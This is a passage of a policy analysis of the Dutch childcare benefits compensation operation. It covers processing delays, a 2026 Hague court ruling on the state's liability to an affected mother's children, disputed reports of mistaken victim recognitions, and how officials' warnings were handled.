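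The government wants to finish paying everyone compensation by the end of 2027. SGH was completing around 300 claims a month in September 2026 but needed to complete at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Four in five parents chose SGH over the portal, although an offer took three times as long. Palmen set up a taskforce to speed up the process. In October the cabinet also sent parliament a bill that sets clearer steps and deadlines for the help municipalities give, according to Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026).

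Part of the delay comes from the age of the cases, because someone has to work out what a family lost ten years ago and what would have happened otherwise. Redacting and handing over a file alone took 91 days on average in 2025. The quick test was also unreliable. It rejected 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised, about a third of all recognised victims, although some may have qualified only because the full assessment was so lenient.

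Money that arrives late may not undo the damage either. On 25 November 2026 the district court in The Hague published an interim ruling in a case brought by three children of an affected mother. Over eight years the tax authority had reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 from her, and she lost her home twice. She later got nearly €200,000 back but had to use all of it to pay off debts (van Arendonk, 2026, *Rechter oordeelt*). Under the scheme for children, two of the children had received €8,000 each and the third €6,000.

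The state argued that it was liable to the mother but not to her children. The court partly agreed, because the rules Benefits had broken protect the person who applies for the allowance. But it found that the state had also breached an unwritten duty of care towards the children. Under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, the authorities should have weighed the children's interests. According to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*, they could have foreseen the family's distress, because Benefits kept deducting old debts from new allowances, which created what the court called a snowball effect.

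The ruling does not make the state liable to every child in the scandal. The court called the case exceptional and stressed the size and duration of the repayments. It has not yet set the damages and urged both sides to settle. Setting them will be difficult because other problems in the family may have contributed to the harm. Still, an agency that can foresee a snowball effect has a reason to look at all of a family's debts together before it makes another deduction.

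The Council of State also ruled on the compensation operation that day. On 3 December, members of parliament questioned the government about both rulings (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

### Warnings about paying the wrong people

Officials in the compensation operation also warned that the government was paying too many people. NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 recognised parents were not victims. If that is right, the mistaken payments total at least €600 million, since each recognised parent received at least €30,000.

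The dispute is mainly about parents who said Benefits had sent them no letter, and whom the government believed. According to NL Times, NRC's sources said that successive state secretaries knew the letter records existed but blocked their use. The sources believed that politicians and senior officials were afraid of being accused of treating citizens unfairly again.

Palmen rejected NRC's account as "incorrect and incomplete" in a letter of 3 July. She wrote that the records show that a standard letter went out, but not whether or how the parent responded. She added that a missing response was only one possible sign of bias, and that many parents qualified on several grounds. The government would have to repeat every full assessment, including the conversation with the parent, to find out who had qualified wrongly. She refused because this would cause unrest and delay, and because the government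 had promised parents certainty.

A week later, State Secretary for Finance Eerenberg also acknowledged in written answers to parliament (*Antwoord van staatssecretaris Eerenberg (Financiën)*, 2026) that before 2024 staff had questioned the generosity of the policy and found it implausible that so many letters had gone missing. One had pointed out that information about sent letters existed. The compensation office judged each warning by the existing policy, then confirmed the policy or adjusted it slightly.

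The answers also concern a family that received €718,250 in total. The children brought a civil case, in which the state produced records of letters to the mother. In June 2026 the district court of Midden-Nederland found no unlawful conduct in the disputed decisions. Eerenberg stressed that the court had not ruled on whether the mother deserved her status as a victim. By then the state had used the letter records in eight civil cases. In each, it had compensated a parent for a missing response although it had found letters. These families had chosen to sue, so their cases are weak evidence about other families.

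About 34,000 parents had been recognised at least partly because of institutional bias. Nobody knows whether NRC's figure is right, but if it is, more than half of them should not have been recognised. Palmen is right that a letter in the records cannot settle an individual case, but that does not rebut the charge that officials were ignored, and Eerenberg's answers largely support that charge.

The choice made in 2020 was defensible. In the CAF cases there really was no central record of letters, parliament broadly supported believing the parents, and paying someone too much does far less harm than ruining a family. Failing to check the assumption later is harder to defend. A concrete report about the records came in the summer of 2024. The members of parliament who asked about the Midden-Nederland case said that the then state secretary had received a memo about the records in November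 2024, and Eerenberg did not dispute it. Telling the state secretary was evidently not enough to get the assumption checked promptly. In March 2025 the compensation office agreed to pay €430,250 to the mother in that case, and parliament did not get the auditors' findings until February 2026.

The extra cases also delayed help for genuine victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026).

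At both Benefits and the compensation operation, the warnings that officials ignored contradicted a policy with strong political support, and the people who assessed them took this policy as their starting point. Politicians feared looking soft on fraud in 2013 and, after 2020, looking harsh towards its supposed perpetrators. Financial pressure cannot explain why officials ignored these warnings. Corrections at Benefits brought in money, and managers had savings to deliver, but ignoring the warnings in the compensation operation cost the state money.

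An agency that only removes the reward for finding fraud may therefore make the opposite error. Someone who did not set the policy has to judge the warning and be free to test the assumption behind it. The compensation office could have asked outside assessors to re-examine 300 randomly chosen files from the 34,000, which would have been enough to estimate the share of wrong decisions to within about six percentage points. Some parents would have had the burden of telling their story again, but the government could have promised beforehand that nobody in the sample would lose compensation.
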